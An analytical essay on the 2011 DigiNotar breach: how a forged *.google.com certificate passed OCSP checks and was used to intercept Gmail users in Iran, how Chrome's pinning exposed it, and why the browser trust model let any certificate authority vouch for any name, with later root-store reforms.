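A browser that checks a certificate through OCSP sends the authority little more than a serial number. The authority's server, known as a responder, returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". When browsers in Iran received the forged \*.google.com certificate, many sent its serial number to DigiNotar, whose responder had no record of it and returned "good".

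Prins explains that under RFC 2560, the standard of the time, "good" was the normal answer for a serial number without a record. It meant that the authority had not revoked the number, and did not imply that it had ever issued a certificate with that number. The system relied on each authority knowing what it had signed. Once an intruder had deleted the records, a forged certificate that DigiNotar had no knowledge of passed the check as easily as a genuine one.

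Revoking the certificate was awkward for the same reason. When DigiNotar finally learned of it on 29 August, staff could not find its serial number in the software, so they had to create a second certificate with the same number and revoke that.

On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule, and the responder began answering "revoked" for every serial number that was not in the back-office records. This covered forgeries that nobody had discovered yet, but it would not have caught one that copied the serial number of a genuine certificate.

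### Intercepted Google traffic in August

The responder's logs show that the first three queries about the certificate came within an hour on 30 July, from an Iranian address that had also connected to DigiNotar's hacked web server. These queries look like a test. One timeline in the report by Hoogstraaten and colleagues dates the first query to 27 July, but 30 July is more credible because the report's log analysis gives an exact time on that day.

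Early on 4 August, queries about the certificate rose sharply. They were still arriving from new IP addresses when DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 7.09 pm on 29 August. By then the responder had returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different IP addresses.

After the Comodo attack, browser makers worried that an interceptor would block OCSP queries. The interceptor in the DigiNotar attack evidently let many through. There was little reason to block them while DigiNotar's answers did not report the certificate as revoked. A record of the victims exists only because these queries got through.

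It would be a mistake to quote 300,000, the number of addresses, as the number of people affected. The investigators called the count "a very rough approximation". It can be too low because an office or household may share one address, and too high because one person can appear under several addresses as a connection changes. It also leaves out some older browsers, including Internet Explorer 6, which made no OCSP queries.

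About 95% of the queries (634,665 of 665,974) came from Iran. The total includes about 11,700 queries that did not receive the answer "good", presumably because they arrived after the revocation. The summary of the final report applies the same 95% to addresses, while Prins had earlier put Iran's share of addresses above 99%. The final report also mentions about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be some 2% of the total. These differences do not change the conclusion that most of the users were in Iran, because the foreign addresses that the investigators sampled were mainly proxies, virtual private networks (VPNs) and exit points of the Tor anonymity network, whose users may well have been in Iran too.

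The queries came from 143 separately run networks, mostly Internet providers, with 60% of the queries coming from four Iranian networks. The investigators saw no narrow target in this spread and thought the attacker might have wanted to reach as many people as possible.

Everything a victim sent to a Google service was at risk. The attacker could read mail in transit and capture a password or a login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in. Either would give access to years of stored mail, and to documents and location data held by Google. The attacker could then use the mailbox to reset the victim's Facebook or Twitter password. Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and in again, and preferably to change their passwords, because a stolen cookie could remain valid for some time.

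It is unknown how often any of this happened. The responder's logs show that browsers received the forged certificate, but not what the attacker did with the connection. The attacker may have relayed the traffic to Google, or shown some users a false login page. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggested that Google's data might show whether anyone had used the stolen logins.

The logs also contain 545 queries about eight other serial numbers that matched no known certificate, some of them from before the mass interception. These could have come from smaller interceptions or from the intruder's own tests.

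### How users reached the wrong server

The investigators considered three ways the attacker could have redirected users and tested them against two features of the logs: queries came from proxies and VPNs abroad, and the volume of queries repeatedly rose to a peak and then suddenly fell.

Equipment that carries all of a provider's traffic could have intercepted connections directly. But it should not have been able to redirect the traffic of people in Iran who used a foreign VPN, because that traffic passes through an encrypted tunnel. Direct interception also would not explain the peaks.

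The attacker might instead have changed Google's entry on a high-level DNS server in Iran. This would explain how VPN users were affected, because by default their computers still queried a local DNS server for Google's address, received the false one, and then connected to it through the VPN. In that case, however, Hoogstraaten and colleagues would have expected the number of queries to grow without sudden drops.

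They thought DNS cache poisoning was the most likely method. A provider's DNS server stores the answers it receives from servers above it and reuses them for a set time. An attacker who floods it with forged answers may get it to store one, and it will then give customers the false address until the entry expires. Queries would drop each time a forged entry expired and peak again each time the attacker planted a new one. This would affect VPN users for the same reason as before.

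The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Someone who controlled a DNS server could also have produced peaks and drops by switching the false entry on and off. The investigators acknowledged that they could not settle the question without detailed knowledge of Iran's networks.

### The warning in Chrome

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open Gmail and showed a certificate warning. He asked whether he was under attack.

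The forged certificate had passed the usual tests, but Chrome also checked certificate chains for Google's own sites against a built-in list of acceptable keys, a technique called certificate pinning. This certificate's chain led to DigiNotar and contained none of these keys, so Chrome blocked the page.

Others soon reported the same warning, and somebody posted the certificate online. On 29 August the German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. This was seven weeks after the intruder created the certificate and almost six weeks after DigiNotar found the first forgeries. Within days browser makers and the Dutch government withdrew trust in DigiNotar, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt.

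Pinning worked because it did not depend on DigiNotar. DigiNotar's signature, records and OCSP answers were all either influenced by the intruder or based on incomplete information, while Chrome's list came from Google, which knew what keys its own sites used. Relying on this list also limited the protection to Chrome users and to the sites on it. If the attacker had instead used one of the forged login.yahoo.com certificates, a check on Google's keys would not have revealed it.

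Detection also required a user who took the warning seriously and knew where to report it. By the time someone did, the attack had been running at full scale for more than three weeks, and other Chrome users in Iran had presumably seen the same warning.

### Who was responsible

The intruder left a message in a script on one of the servers. It included the Persian phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which the investigators translated as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase had appeared after the Comodo attack, and the intruder also used it as the domain name on a forged certificate. In September ComodoHacker, the self-described lone Iranian behind the earlier attack, claimed responsibility for this one too. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* lists the claim under its title, "Striking Back…".

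ComodoHacker presented the attack as revenge for Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslims in July 1995 after Dutch peacekeepers failed to protect them. In a message that SecurityWeek quotes, he wrote that he had attacked DigiNotar on the anniversary "without more thinking". The first forgeries date from the day before the anniversary, but the intruder had been in the network since 17 June and had spent a week working out how to sign certificates, which does not suggest an impulsive attack.

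Fox-IT's final report confirms that the phrase was on the server, but by then the phrase had been public for months and anybody could have copied it. SecurityWeek went too far when it reported that Fox-IT had confirmed the hacker's claims.

A small program that ComodoHacker published is better evidence. Hoogstraaten and colleagues mention in a footnote that he had signed it with the \*.google.com certificate used in the interception. Signing it required the matching private key, so he either took part in the operation or got the key from somebody who did. He had given the same kind of proof in the Comodo case, and the two proofs together make a connection between the attacks very likely.

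The evidence for an intruder in Iran is also fairly good. The intruder normally connected through proxies in other countries, but on 24 July a request for the hidden file manager came directly from an Iranian broadband subscriber's address. Five seconds later another request came through one of the usual proxies, apparently to correct the mistake. The same Iranian address had sent OCSP queries about a forged login.yahoo.com certificate, beginning less than two hours after the certificate was created, when few others could have known its serial number. It had also downloaded files from a server in Britain to which one of the intruder's tools connected.

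A careless mistake seems a simpler explanation for the Iranian addresses than a false trail, which would have had to be consistent across three separate sets of logs, one of them on a foreign server. Still, Hallam-Baker had warned after the Comodo attack that Iranian addresses could be a false trail, and an intruder could have worked through a hijacked computer in Iran.

As with Comodo, the intruder and the interceptor may have been different people, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues used different words for the two roles. They also left open whether "the intruder" was one person or several. Prins found some of the tools amateurish and others very advanced, which could mean a team or one person with uneven skills. Still, the roles were closely connected. The first test of the \*.google.com certificate came from an address near the one the intruder had accidentally revealed, and both addresses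 had used the hidden file manager.

The final report does not name the Iranian government. The investigators concluded that the intruder appeared to want to spy on a large number of people in Iran, and they gave the addresses and other identifying details to the Dutch police. The interception reached customers of many providers for more than three weeks, and a security service has much more use for so many people's mail than a lone hacker does. Both points favour state involvement. The preferred technical explanation, cache poisoning, is slight evidence against it, because cache poisoning does not require control of the providers, and a government with that control would have had simpler methods. State involvement in the interception seems more likely than not, but the published evidence does not show who ordered it, or whether ComodoHacker worked for the people who read the mail or only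 gave them the key.

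## Why any authority could vouch for any name

DigiNotar did not supply the certificates for Google's websites, but browsers without a built-in list like Chrome's still accepted the forged \*.google.com certificate. They were designed to treat DigiNotar's signature on a certificate for Google as equal to the signature of the authority Google had chosen.

### The acceptance rule

Write *S* for the set of authorities that a browser accepts, *n* for a name such as mail.google.com, and *k* for a public key. Apart from the checks on dates and revocation, the rule is:

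*The browser accepts k for n if at least one authority in S has signed the pair (n, k).*

Browsers accepted a key for a website's name if any authority they trusted had signed a certificate linking the two. A stricter rule would accept the key only if the signature came from the authority the name's owner had chosen. In 2011 browsers did not know which authority that was, except for the few sites on a built-in list like Chrome's.

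However carefully Google chose its authority, the choice therefore determined only where its own certificate came from. Every other authority stayed in *S* and could still sign for Google's name. Durumeric and colleagues gave the example of a google.com certificate signed by a German university. If the university controls an accepted signing certificate, browsers have no technical reason to prefer a google.com certificate signed by Google itself.

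*F-PKI* (Chuat and Krähenbühl, 2021), a proposal for a more flexible certificate system, gives a more formal version. It assigns every key a "realm", the set of names for which its holder may issue certificates. An ordinary website's realm is empty, so it cannot issue certificates. An unrestricted authority's realm contains every name. When one authority certifies another, the second authority's realm includes only names that are in both the first authority's realm and the realm stated on the new certificate, so realms can shrink along a chain but never grow.

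An authority can limit the names an intermediate can vouch for, for instance to those ending in .nl, by adding a field called a name constraint to the certificate it signs for the intermediate. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar only for .nl names, they would all have rejected the \*.google.com certificate. But DigiNotar could not then have served a Dutch company with a .com address, which is one reason an authority would not want such a limit.

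### Authorities the browser has never heard of

*S* starts with the authorities in the root store. Any member can add another by signing an intermediate certificate for it, and the new member can do the same unless a constraint forbids it. *S* is thus the smallest set that contains every authority in the root store and everyone a member of *S* has certified as an authority.

In 2011 browsers had no complete list of the intermediate authorities they trusted. A browser usually learned that an intermediate existed only when a server sent its certificate. Nobody else had a complete list either. Durumeric and colleagues noted in 2013 that the public discovered intermediates only when somebody came across certificates those intermediates had signed. An authority can limit how many levels of further intermediates may appear below an intermediate, but 43% of the signing certificates in their data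 had no such limit.

Users of a new copy of Windows could not even see most of the authorities it trusted. In *Certified Lies*, Soghoian and Stamm found that the list of trusted authorities in a fresh copy of Windows Vista or Windows 7 showed fewer than 15, while Microsoft accepted 264. When a user visited a site whose chain led to one of the others, Windows downloaded the root from Microsoft without showing a message. Microsoft described this in its documentation for developers.

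### How weak is a system with many authorities?

A short calculation shows that this system is weaker than its weakest member. People often understate the problem by saying that the system is only as weak as that member, as EFF did when it wrote that HTTPS is only as strong as the practices of the "least trustworthy/competent CA".

Suppose there are *m* authorities, and that authority *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of failing in a given year. Failing here means that an attacker gets certificates from it for names of the attacker's choice. If the failures are independent, the chance that all *m* authorities get through the year is the product of their separate chances of doing so. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

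1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ)

If authority *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of failing in a given year, the probability that at least one authority fails that year is no smaller than the largest *p*ᵢ, because the weakest authority's failure is enough. It is no larger than the sum of all the *p*ᵢ, because the sum counts a year with several failures more than once. Both limits hold even if the failures are not independent.

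Two invented examples show how far apart the limits can be. In the first, each of 600 authorities has a 0.1% chance of failing. In the second, 599 authorities each have a 0.01% chance, and one badly run authority has a 20% chance. The figures in the last column apply when the website has chosen one of the good authorities and browsers accept only that one for its name.

| Invented example | At least one of all the authorities fails | At least two fail in the same year | The site's chosen authority fails |
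|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at 0.1% | 45% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 599 at 0.01%, one at 20% | 25% | 1.3% | 0.01% |

The saying roughly fits the second example, where the bad authority accounts for most of the risk and removing it would lower the total from 25% to about 6%. The saying is completely wrong in the first example, where all the authorities are equally weak and the risk to the whole system is about 450 times the risk from any one of them. Removing a single authority there makes no noticeable difference, and browser makers would have to remove 300 to lower the risk from 45% to 26%. Anyone trying to make the system safer needs to know which example is closer to reality, because the first calls for having far fewer authorities and the second for finding the bad one.

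In both examples, a site gains almost nothing by choosing its authority carefully. In the second, a careful choice would cut the site's risk to 0.01% if only the chosen authority could vouch for it, but because any authority can, the risk is 25% whichever one it chooses. These percentages are the chance that somebody becomes able to forge a certificate for the site. The chance that somebody then attacks the site is lower.

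Assuming that authorities fail independently is convenient but surely wrong. If many authorities run the same faulty software, their failures come together, and the chance of at least one failure in a year drops towards the largest *p*ᵢ. ComodoHacker said he had tried several large authorities before he turned to their resellers. When attackers look for the easiest way in like this, better security at one authority partly shifts the risk to another instead of removing it.

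The only numbers from the time that resemble a failure rate come from revocation lists, where an authority can give a reason for each revocation. By October 2011, EFF (2011) had found 14 authorities that gave "CA compromise" as the reason for at least one revocation, up from 10 in June. Four more in about four months, out of some 600, would be roughly 2% a year for each authority, twenty times the rate in the first example. At that rate, a system of 600 authorities would almost never go a year without a failure.

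This figure is unreliable. An authority chooses which reason to give and need not explain what happened, and EFF wrote only that the four had "experienced or discovered" an incident in those months. The figure may also miss compromises, because more than 900,000 revocations gave no reason and an authority that has not noticed an intruder would not revoke certificates in response. Still, the data suggest that the invented 0.1% was not alarmist for 2011.

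### One chain and many alternative chains

The weakest-link metaphor fits a single certificate chain well. If an attacker obtains an intermediate's signing key, a secure root above it doesn't help. If the root has a 0.01% chance of failure and the intermediate has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.11%, and each further link raises it a little.

The authorities in *S* are alternatives, each at the top of its own chains. This helps website owners, who can buy from another authority if one goes out of business. But an attacker also needs to exploit only one of them, so adding an authority makes certificates easier to forge as well as easier to get.

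Browsers could instead require signatures from more than one authority. In the first invented example, the chance that two or more authorities fail in the same year is 12%, compared with 45% for at least one. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar scheme. An authority sends each certificate to a large group of independent witnesses before issuing it, and browsers accept the certificate only if enough witnesses, for instance half, have signed it too. The prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into a single signature of roughly 100 bytes.

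A witness's signature gives less assurance than a second authority's, though. Syta and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only the authority has the information to judge whether a key belongs to a name. The witnesses can check that a certificate follows the rules and keep a record of it. An attacker with a stolen key must then either corrupt many witnesses or let honest ones see the forgery, which is a good deterrent to anyone who wants secrecy. But the 12% in the table would require every certificate to have two signers who had each checked control of the domain, and every website would have to pay for both checks.

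### Counting the authorities

In 2010 EFF tried to measure how large *S* was in practice with a project called the SSL Observatory. It downloaded every publicly visible certificate from the Internet's IPv4 addresses, the older and then almost universal kind, and traced who had signed them. It found some 650 organisations that Mozilla or Microsoft accepted as authorities, directly or through an intermediate. EFF later summarised the results as more than 600 authorities in at least 52 countries.

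Durumeric and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale between June 2012 and August 2013. They scanned the same address space 110 times from a single workstation at the University of Michigan, and each scan took about 18 hours. The scanner looked for machines that accepted connections on the HTTPS port, connected to each one, and saved the certificates they sent. The researchers then checked the chains against the root stores of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. When a server had sent an incomplete chain, they added intermediates from earlier scans, because browsers tolerate such errors.

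Researchers collected 42.4 million different certificates. On 22 March 2013, which they chose for detailed analysis, 1,832 valid signing certificates led to an accepted root. Those certificates named 683 organisations in 57 countries, including museums, libraries and a religious institution. Only about a fifth of the organisations were commercial certificate authorities, but they had signed 94% of the website certificates.

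Only 7 of the 1,832 signing certificates had name constraints, so the other 1,825 could sign for any name. Three of the seven seemed to be Comodo's tests. The other four limited Intel and a Louisiana health system to their own domains, barred the US State Department from signing for military addresses, and restricted a Greek academic authority to four domain endings, including .gr and .edu.

The scans could miss an intermediate that had not yet signed a certificate for a public website, so there may have been more. The three root stores together contained 348 roots. Of these, 121 had not signed any website certificate that the researchers saw, but each was still a possible source of forgeries.

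#### Names on certificates and holders of keys

Phillip Hallam-Baker, who had written for Comodo after the 2011 attack, disputed these counts. In a mailing-list discussion years later, he called the comparison based on EFF's count "utterly bogus". A certificate can carry one organisation's name while another holds the private key, and only the key holder can sign. Hallam-Baker (2019) gave the example of DFN, the German research network, which had provided signing certificates for its members. He said DFN kept all the private keys and did not let members issue certificates for arbitrary names. He also said that DFN had confirmed this after EFF's study and that EFF had not corrected its figures.

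If Hallam-Baker is right, the German university that could sign for google.com was a poor example, and the total would be much lower, because DFN accounted for 311 of the 683 organisations that Durumeric and colleagues found. His numbers are less reliable. He attributed to EFF a count of 1,800 that seems to come from the Michigan study, and his claim that it was too high by at least 650 is hard to reconcile with the 311 attributed to DFN. He also claimed that commercial authorities held at least 95% of the signing keys, but gave no data.

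Later research supports his general point. Ma, Mason and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, compared the names on certificates with the Common CA Database, where authorities declare their certificates to browser makers. In July 2020, 3,813 root and intermediate certificates could sign for at least one major root store. They named 685 organisations but had only 132 registered owners. The intermediates alone named 637 organisations and had 90 registered owners.

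The names mislead because companies use brands and sell their keys to one another. Two roots with almost identical names, both apparently belonging to a company called UserTrust, were in the hands of two competitors, DigiCert and Sectigo (formerly Comodo). Ma and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for an intermediate:

- the root authority runs it and owns it
- the root authority runs it, but it legally belongs to another company
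- another company both owns it and holds its key

Only in the last case does the intermediate bring in a new key holder whom the browser maker has not selected.

The database has faults too. It lists as owner whoever handles the paperwork, which is not always the company that controls the key, and it was missing a fifth of the issuers that Ma and colleagues examined. Still, 132 must be much closer than 685 to the number of independent key holders. At the invented failure rate of 0.1% a year for each authority, 685 authorities would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure in a year, and 132 would have about a 12% chance. EFF's warning about the number of authorities was therefore probably exaggerated, though not baseless.

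A count of key holders can also understate the number of ways into the system. Comodo's Italian partner never held a signing key, so none of these studies would have counted it, yet its password was enough to obtain nine certificates. A full count would also include every account that could make an authority sign without a further check, and no study of certificates can reveal how many of those there are.

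#### Today's root stores

Mozilla's list of trusted root certificates has stayed about the same length for fifteen years. Soghoian and Stamm reported 144 roots for Firefox around 2010, Durumeric and colleagues reported 149 in 2013, and Ma and colleagues reported 147 in 2020, belonging to 52 owners. In October 2025, Mozilla's Ben Wilson counted 144 in *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs*. His figure covers only roots that Firefox accepts for websites, while the older figures may include some for email.

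The number has probably fallen since. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) reported in *Mozilla News* that Mozilla was about to remove 13 roots entirely and stop accepting another 11 for websites, while 30 requests to join were pending. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026), the final announcement, has a slightly longer list. If all of these roots were among the 144 and Mozilla has added none since, about 120 remain. Most of the affected roots were simply old, or their owners had newer ones.

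Chrome used to rely on the operating system's root store on Windows and Macs, but now has its own. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) doesn't limit the total number of roots, but from September 2027 it limits each owner to two, not counting any that Chrome is already phasing out. Google says this limit reduces the attack surface. Google also expects each root to be useful enough to Chrome's users to justify its risk, mainly by being used on websites. That requirement would have excluded many of the 121 roots that were idle in 2013.

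The limit of two roots per company reduces the number of keys but not the number of companies. If a company keeps its roots in the same building under the same staff, an intruder who reaches one may well reach the others, as happened at DigiNotar. In that case, cutting a company from five roots to two improves security less than removing three separate companies would. Fewer keys are still easier to watch, and Chrome is also retiring keys more than 15 years old.

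Control of intermediates has changed more. An authority in Chrome's store must now get Google's approval before it signs an intermediate for an outside company that will hold the key. Apple intends to introduce a similar requirement, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). Apple's representative, Dustin Hollenback, described such delegation as an expansion of trust. Apple would want to approve each new certificate, even if it had approved the same company before, and would hold the root authority fully responsible for what the company does. Together with the shared database, this makes it harder for new members to join *S* unnoticed, but any member without name constraints can still sign for any name.

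### Certificates by government order

Soghoian and Stamm described an attack that requires no break-in, which they called compelled certificate creation. A government orders an authority in its own country to issue a false certificate, then uses it to intercept traffic. To comply, the authority only has to skip its check on who controls the domain.

A government could request a certificate for each website it wanted to impersonate. Soghoian and Stamm thought governments would more likely demand an intermediate certificate, which would let them sign for any number of websites without asking the authority each time or telling it which ones. In their hypothetical example, the US National Security Agency compels the American company VeriSign to certify a false key for the Commercial Bank of Dubai. The bank's real certificate came from Etisalat in the United Arab Emirates, but browsers would also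 accept one signed by VeriSign.

Some governments ran their own authorities, so they would not have needed to compel anyone. Microsoft's list included authorities run by more than 20 countries and territories, including Austria and Uruguay, usually for good reasons such as national identity cards. Soghoian and Stamm gave two reasons why a government would still prefer to use a company. Many governments, including those of Britain, Israel and Singapore, had no authority of their own in the main browsers. And a forged certificate signed by a state authority would give anyone with a copy "absolute proof" of that state's involvement.

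DigiNotar's case weakens the second reason. The forged Google certificate's chain led to a Dutch company that had no wish to spy on Iranians. A signature shows which key was used but not who ordered its use, so a government caught this way could blame an intruder, though it would still have a lot to explain.

Soghoian and Stamm said they had no direct evidence of such an attack, and relied instead on marketing material. In October 2009 one of them attended a closed trade conference on surveillance in Washington, where an Arizona company called Packet Forensics was advertising small, covert network devices. They concluded from its brochures that the devices could intercept encrypted connections with deceptively obtained certificates, and that somebody was probably using them this way. The product shows that its vendor expected customers, but it is thin evidence that any authority had signed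 a false certificate under orders. EFF likewise claimed only "circumstantial evidence that this may happen".

The attack exposes a weakness in the acceptance rule whether or not it had already happened. Better passwords and firewalls do not prevent it, because the authority cooperates. The risk grows with the number of governments that have power over at least one member of *S*, so a second authority in the same country adds little. In 2013 around half of the signing certificates belonged to organisations in the United States or Germany, but the other half were spread over 55 countries.

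A company may also resist a court order. A representative of one authority told Soghoian and Stamm that its emergency plans covered such orders, and that he had a "kill switch" that would let him wipe the data centre and move elsewhere. They did not assess whether this would work. In their analysis, they assumed that an authority cannot refuse a lawful order, which seems the safer assumption for anyone who has to rely on certificates.

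### Who pays when an authority fails

DigiNotar's customers, who were mostly Dutch, had chosen the company and could in principle have asked how it protected its keys. The people whose mail was exposed in August 2011 were Google users in Iran, who had no contract with DigiNotar and had probably never heard of it. Neither they nor Google could have avoided the risk by buying certificates from another authority.

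Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. In the second invented example, the bad authority raises the yearly chance of a failure from about 6% to about 25% for every website in the world. It may have only a few hundred customers, so if it spent more on security, nearly all of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing.

An authority's customers have little reason to demand the extra spending. They can't see how it protects its keys, and even if they could tell a careful authority from a careless one, paying for the careful one would protect them very little, as Google's case shows. A careful authority therefore has trouble charging for its care. A cheaper competitor can undercut it, and the competitor's mistakes can still harm the careful authority's customers.

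Authorities do have a reason not to abuse this power. Soghoian and Stamm expected that an authority which knowingly issued a false certificate would damage its reputation, face lawsuits and risk removal from browsers, which would leave it with almost no customers. DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows that the threat of removal can be real. But an authority's losses stop at bankruptcy, however many people its failure has exposed. The threat also depends on browser makers, whom Soghoian and Stamm thought reluctant to carry it out. The largest authorities have so many customers that removing one would break a good part of the web.

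### What the open rule made possible

Still, the rule had practical advantages. A website could buy a certificate from any accepted authority, and it would work at once in browsers whose makers had never heard of the site. By 2013, according to Durumeric and colleagues, 99.4% of the certificates accepted by any major root store were accepted by all of them. A site owner could change authorities without telling anybody, or use certificates from two at the same time. Users did not have to choose between authorities, which they would have had no basis for doing.

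If browsers instead had to check that the right authority had vouched for each name, someone would have to record which authority that was, keep the record up to date and send it to every browser by a route that an attacker could not tamper with. Browser makers can do this for a few important sites, as Google did in Chrome, but not for the whole web.

Websites could also use HTTP Public Key Pinning to tell a browser which key to expect on later visits and for how long. Chuat and Krähenbühl describe why this went badly. It did not protect people visiting a site for the first time. An owner who announced a key without having its private half could lock visitors out of the site. Worse, an attacker who took over a site could announce their own key and demand a ransom for the private half. The major browsers have since dropped the feature. DNS records that name the permitted authorities are easier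 to manage, but an intruder who has broken into an authority can ignore them.

Name constraints would have been simpler, at least for an authority that serves one country or one company. Hallam-Baker says they were impractical for a long time because old browsers could not handle them. If an authority marked a constraint as critical, software that did not understand it had to reject the certificate, and the customer's site would stop working for those users. Without the mark, old software would ignore the constraint. Shumon Huque, whom Hallam-Baker was answering, noted that the few constraints found in 2013 were not marked critical.

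Chuat and Krähenbühl propose a compromise in which any authority could still sign for any name, but each browser would rank some authorities as highly trusted for particular names. A website could have one of these certify a policy, such as a list of the only authorities allowed to issue its certificates. The browser would then reject a certificate from an ordinary authority if it broke the policy. If Google had published such a policy through an authority that browsers ranked highly for its names, DigiNotar's signature would not have been enough to make those browsers accept a certificate for Google.

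The scheme needs new servers that give browsers all the certificates and policies for a name, because otherwise an attacker could hide the policy. The researchers built a working prototype. They expected browser makers to set the rankings at first, with users free to change them. Few users would change them, so the companies that already maintain the root stores would still mostly decide whom to believe.

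## How trust in an authority is withdrawn, and what withdrawal costs

Whoever maintains a root store can also stop accepting an authority in it, which is called distrust. This is a much blunter measure than revocation, in which an authority cancels one of its own certificates. Revocation inconveniences only the holder of that certificate, but it works only if the authority knows the certificate exists and the browser receives notice that it was revoked. Distrust requires neither, but it harms the authority's honest customers, whose websites stop working properly until they get certificates elsewhere.

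### When a revocation check gets no answer

A browser that asks an authority whether a certificate has been revoked may get no reply, for example because the authority's server is down or a hotel's wireless network blocks all traffic until the guest logs in. If the browser then refuses to connect, one broken server can take all of the authority's customers offline. If it connects anyway, an attacker who can block the reply can defeat the check.

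When an online revocation check ended in a network error, browser makers mostly chose to connect anyway. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, wrote in 2012 that such checks were "effectively ignored", as Arnbak and van Eijk note in *Certificate Authority Collapse* (2012).

Langley also objected that each query lets the authority see which IP address is visiting which site. Chrome's alternative was a list of revoked certificates that Google compiles and sends to browsers in advance. An interceptor can't defeat this list by blocking a query, but could try to delay the update. The list also can't include forgeries that nobody has discovered, and after DigiNotar's incomplete revocations in July 2011, browser makers had good reason to think such forgeries existed.

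### Blocking every path to DigiNotar

Microsoft took two DigiNotar roots off its trust list on 29 August, the day after the Iranian user's post about Gmail. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, wrote that this protected users of Windows Vista and later, but that Microsoft was still working on protecting users of Windows XP and Server 2003.

Mozilla's *Dis-trust DigiNotar root certificate* (2011) records its developers' argument over how strict to be. If a browser only removes an authority's root, it treats the authority's certificates as coming from an unknown issuer, and the user can click past the warning. Brian Smith, who wrote the patch, first blocked every certificate issued under DigiNotar's name and allowed no exceptions, which he called "the nuclear option". He then softened the patch so that users could override the warning for certificates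 dated before 1 July 2011, but not for later ones.

Cross-signatures made it harder to withdraw trust in DigiNotar. An authority with its own root may also have another authority sign a certificate for its key, often so that older software without the root will accept it. The key then has two chains above it, and removing one root leaves the other chain intact. Langley listed the known cases. Entrust had signed DigiNotar's root twice and one of DigiNotar's other authorities, CyberTrust had signed another, and the Dutch state had signed one that issued government certificates. An interceptor who sent an Entrust-signed certificate along with a forged one might still have completed a chain to a root that browsers accepted.

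Mozilla needed two updates to close this gap. The first removed the root, but a cross-signed certificate could still pass. The second, which Mozilla (2011) announced on 6 September, marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted. Bob Relyea, another developer, had said that code to block a root along every path had been waiting months for review.

In *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (Voss, 2011), Microsoft announced that it was blocking six more certificates, three signed by Entrust and three by GTE CyberTrust, which brought the total blocked to eleven. On Windows XP and Server 2003, the new update contained only those six, so users also needed the previous one.

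Entrust and CyberTrust kept their places in the root stores. The following year, Mozilla's *Message to Certificate Authorities about Subordinate CAs* warned that Mozilla might remove roots that mis-issue certificates and "any roots that cross-sign them". An authority that vouched for another would then risk its own place in Firefox.

### Replacing the Dutch government's certificates

Few websites outside the Netherlands used DigiNotar, so most of the world could drop it quickly, but the Dutch government could not. Its computer emergency team assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government's certificates separately and that the intruder had not compromised them. At the government's request, Mozilla exempted those certificates from its block. Days later the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew the assurance, and Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced the end of the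 exemption.

The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, addressed the public on television in the early hours of 3 September. According to a cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government had lost confidence in DigiNotar and wanted other suppliers' certificates in place as soon as possible. That same night, after talks with DigiNotar's parent company, the government took over running the certificate systems.

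Arnbak and van Eijk object that no law entitled the government to do this. The objection is weaker if the company agreed. Hoogstraaten and colleagues report that DigiNotar's board took part in appointing the director who acted for the state, though a board in that position could hardly have refused.

The government also gained time by explicitly asking Microsoft to delay an update that would block every DigiNotar certificate. Microsoft delayed it in the Netherlands for a week, and the government later told the Tweede Kamer, in answer to a question, that Microsoft had set no conditions. Some organisations blocked the update manually to gain more time, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. The Dutch Bar went back to exchanging paper with the courts.

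Arnbak and van Eijk conclude that the authorities cared less about confidentiality than about keeping services running. That seems fair, but a week's delay was probably a reasonable risk. The known interception was aimed at people in Iran, and using a forged certificate against Dutch users would also have required redirecting their traffic.

Accounts of the disruption differ. According to the Dutch trade paper Computable, the cabinet told parliament that the government had replaced its certificates immediately and that Microsoft's update had caused problems only at the online desks of a few municipalities. Elsewhere Computable wrote that the replacement took months, and that a quick switch could have stopped the flow of data in the courts or the tax office. Arnbak and van Eijk add that tax advisers were still filing returns with DigiNotar certificates in August 2012. The claim that the replacement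 was immediate is hard to defend, but the other claims are consistent if the slow replacement limited the disruption.

The regulator OPTA oversaw DigiNotar's certificates for legally binding signatures, and it ended the company's registration on 14 September. DigiNotar then had two weeks to revoke the certificates it had issued. Notaries and bailiffs sued to keep theirs until they had new ones, and lost on 27 September. *Hacked Dutch Internet company declared bankrupt* (2011) reported that a court in Haarlem had granted DigiNotar's bankruptcy filing on 20 September, 22 days after the first browser makers acted, and had appointed a trustee to liquidate the company.

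The trustee challenged OPTA's decision, arguing that nobody had found a forged signature certificate and that the regulator should have given DigiNotar time to fix its security. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (February 2012) rejected this on the grounds that an intruder had reached the server, so even if nobody had misused it yet, somebody could have done so at any moment. Browser makers had applied much the same standard. They did not wait for proof of each forgery, because DigiNotar's records could no longer provide it.

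### Why browser makers kept Comodo

Mozilla gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar. The company had revoked forged certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many other forged certificates existed. Attackers were already using forged certificates. Comodo, by contrast, had detected, contained and promptly reported its breach.

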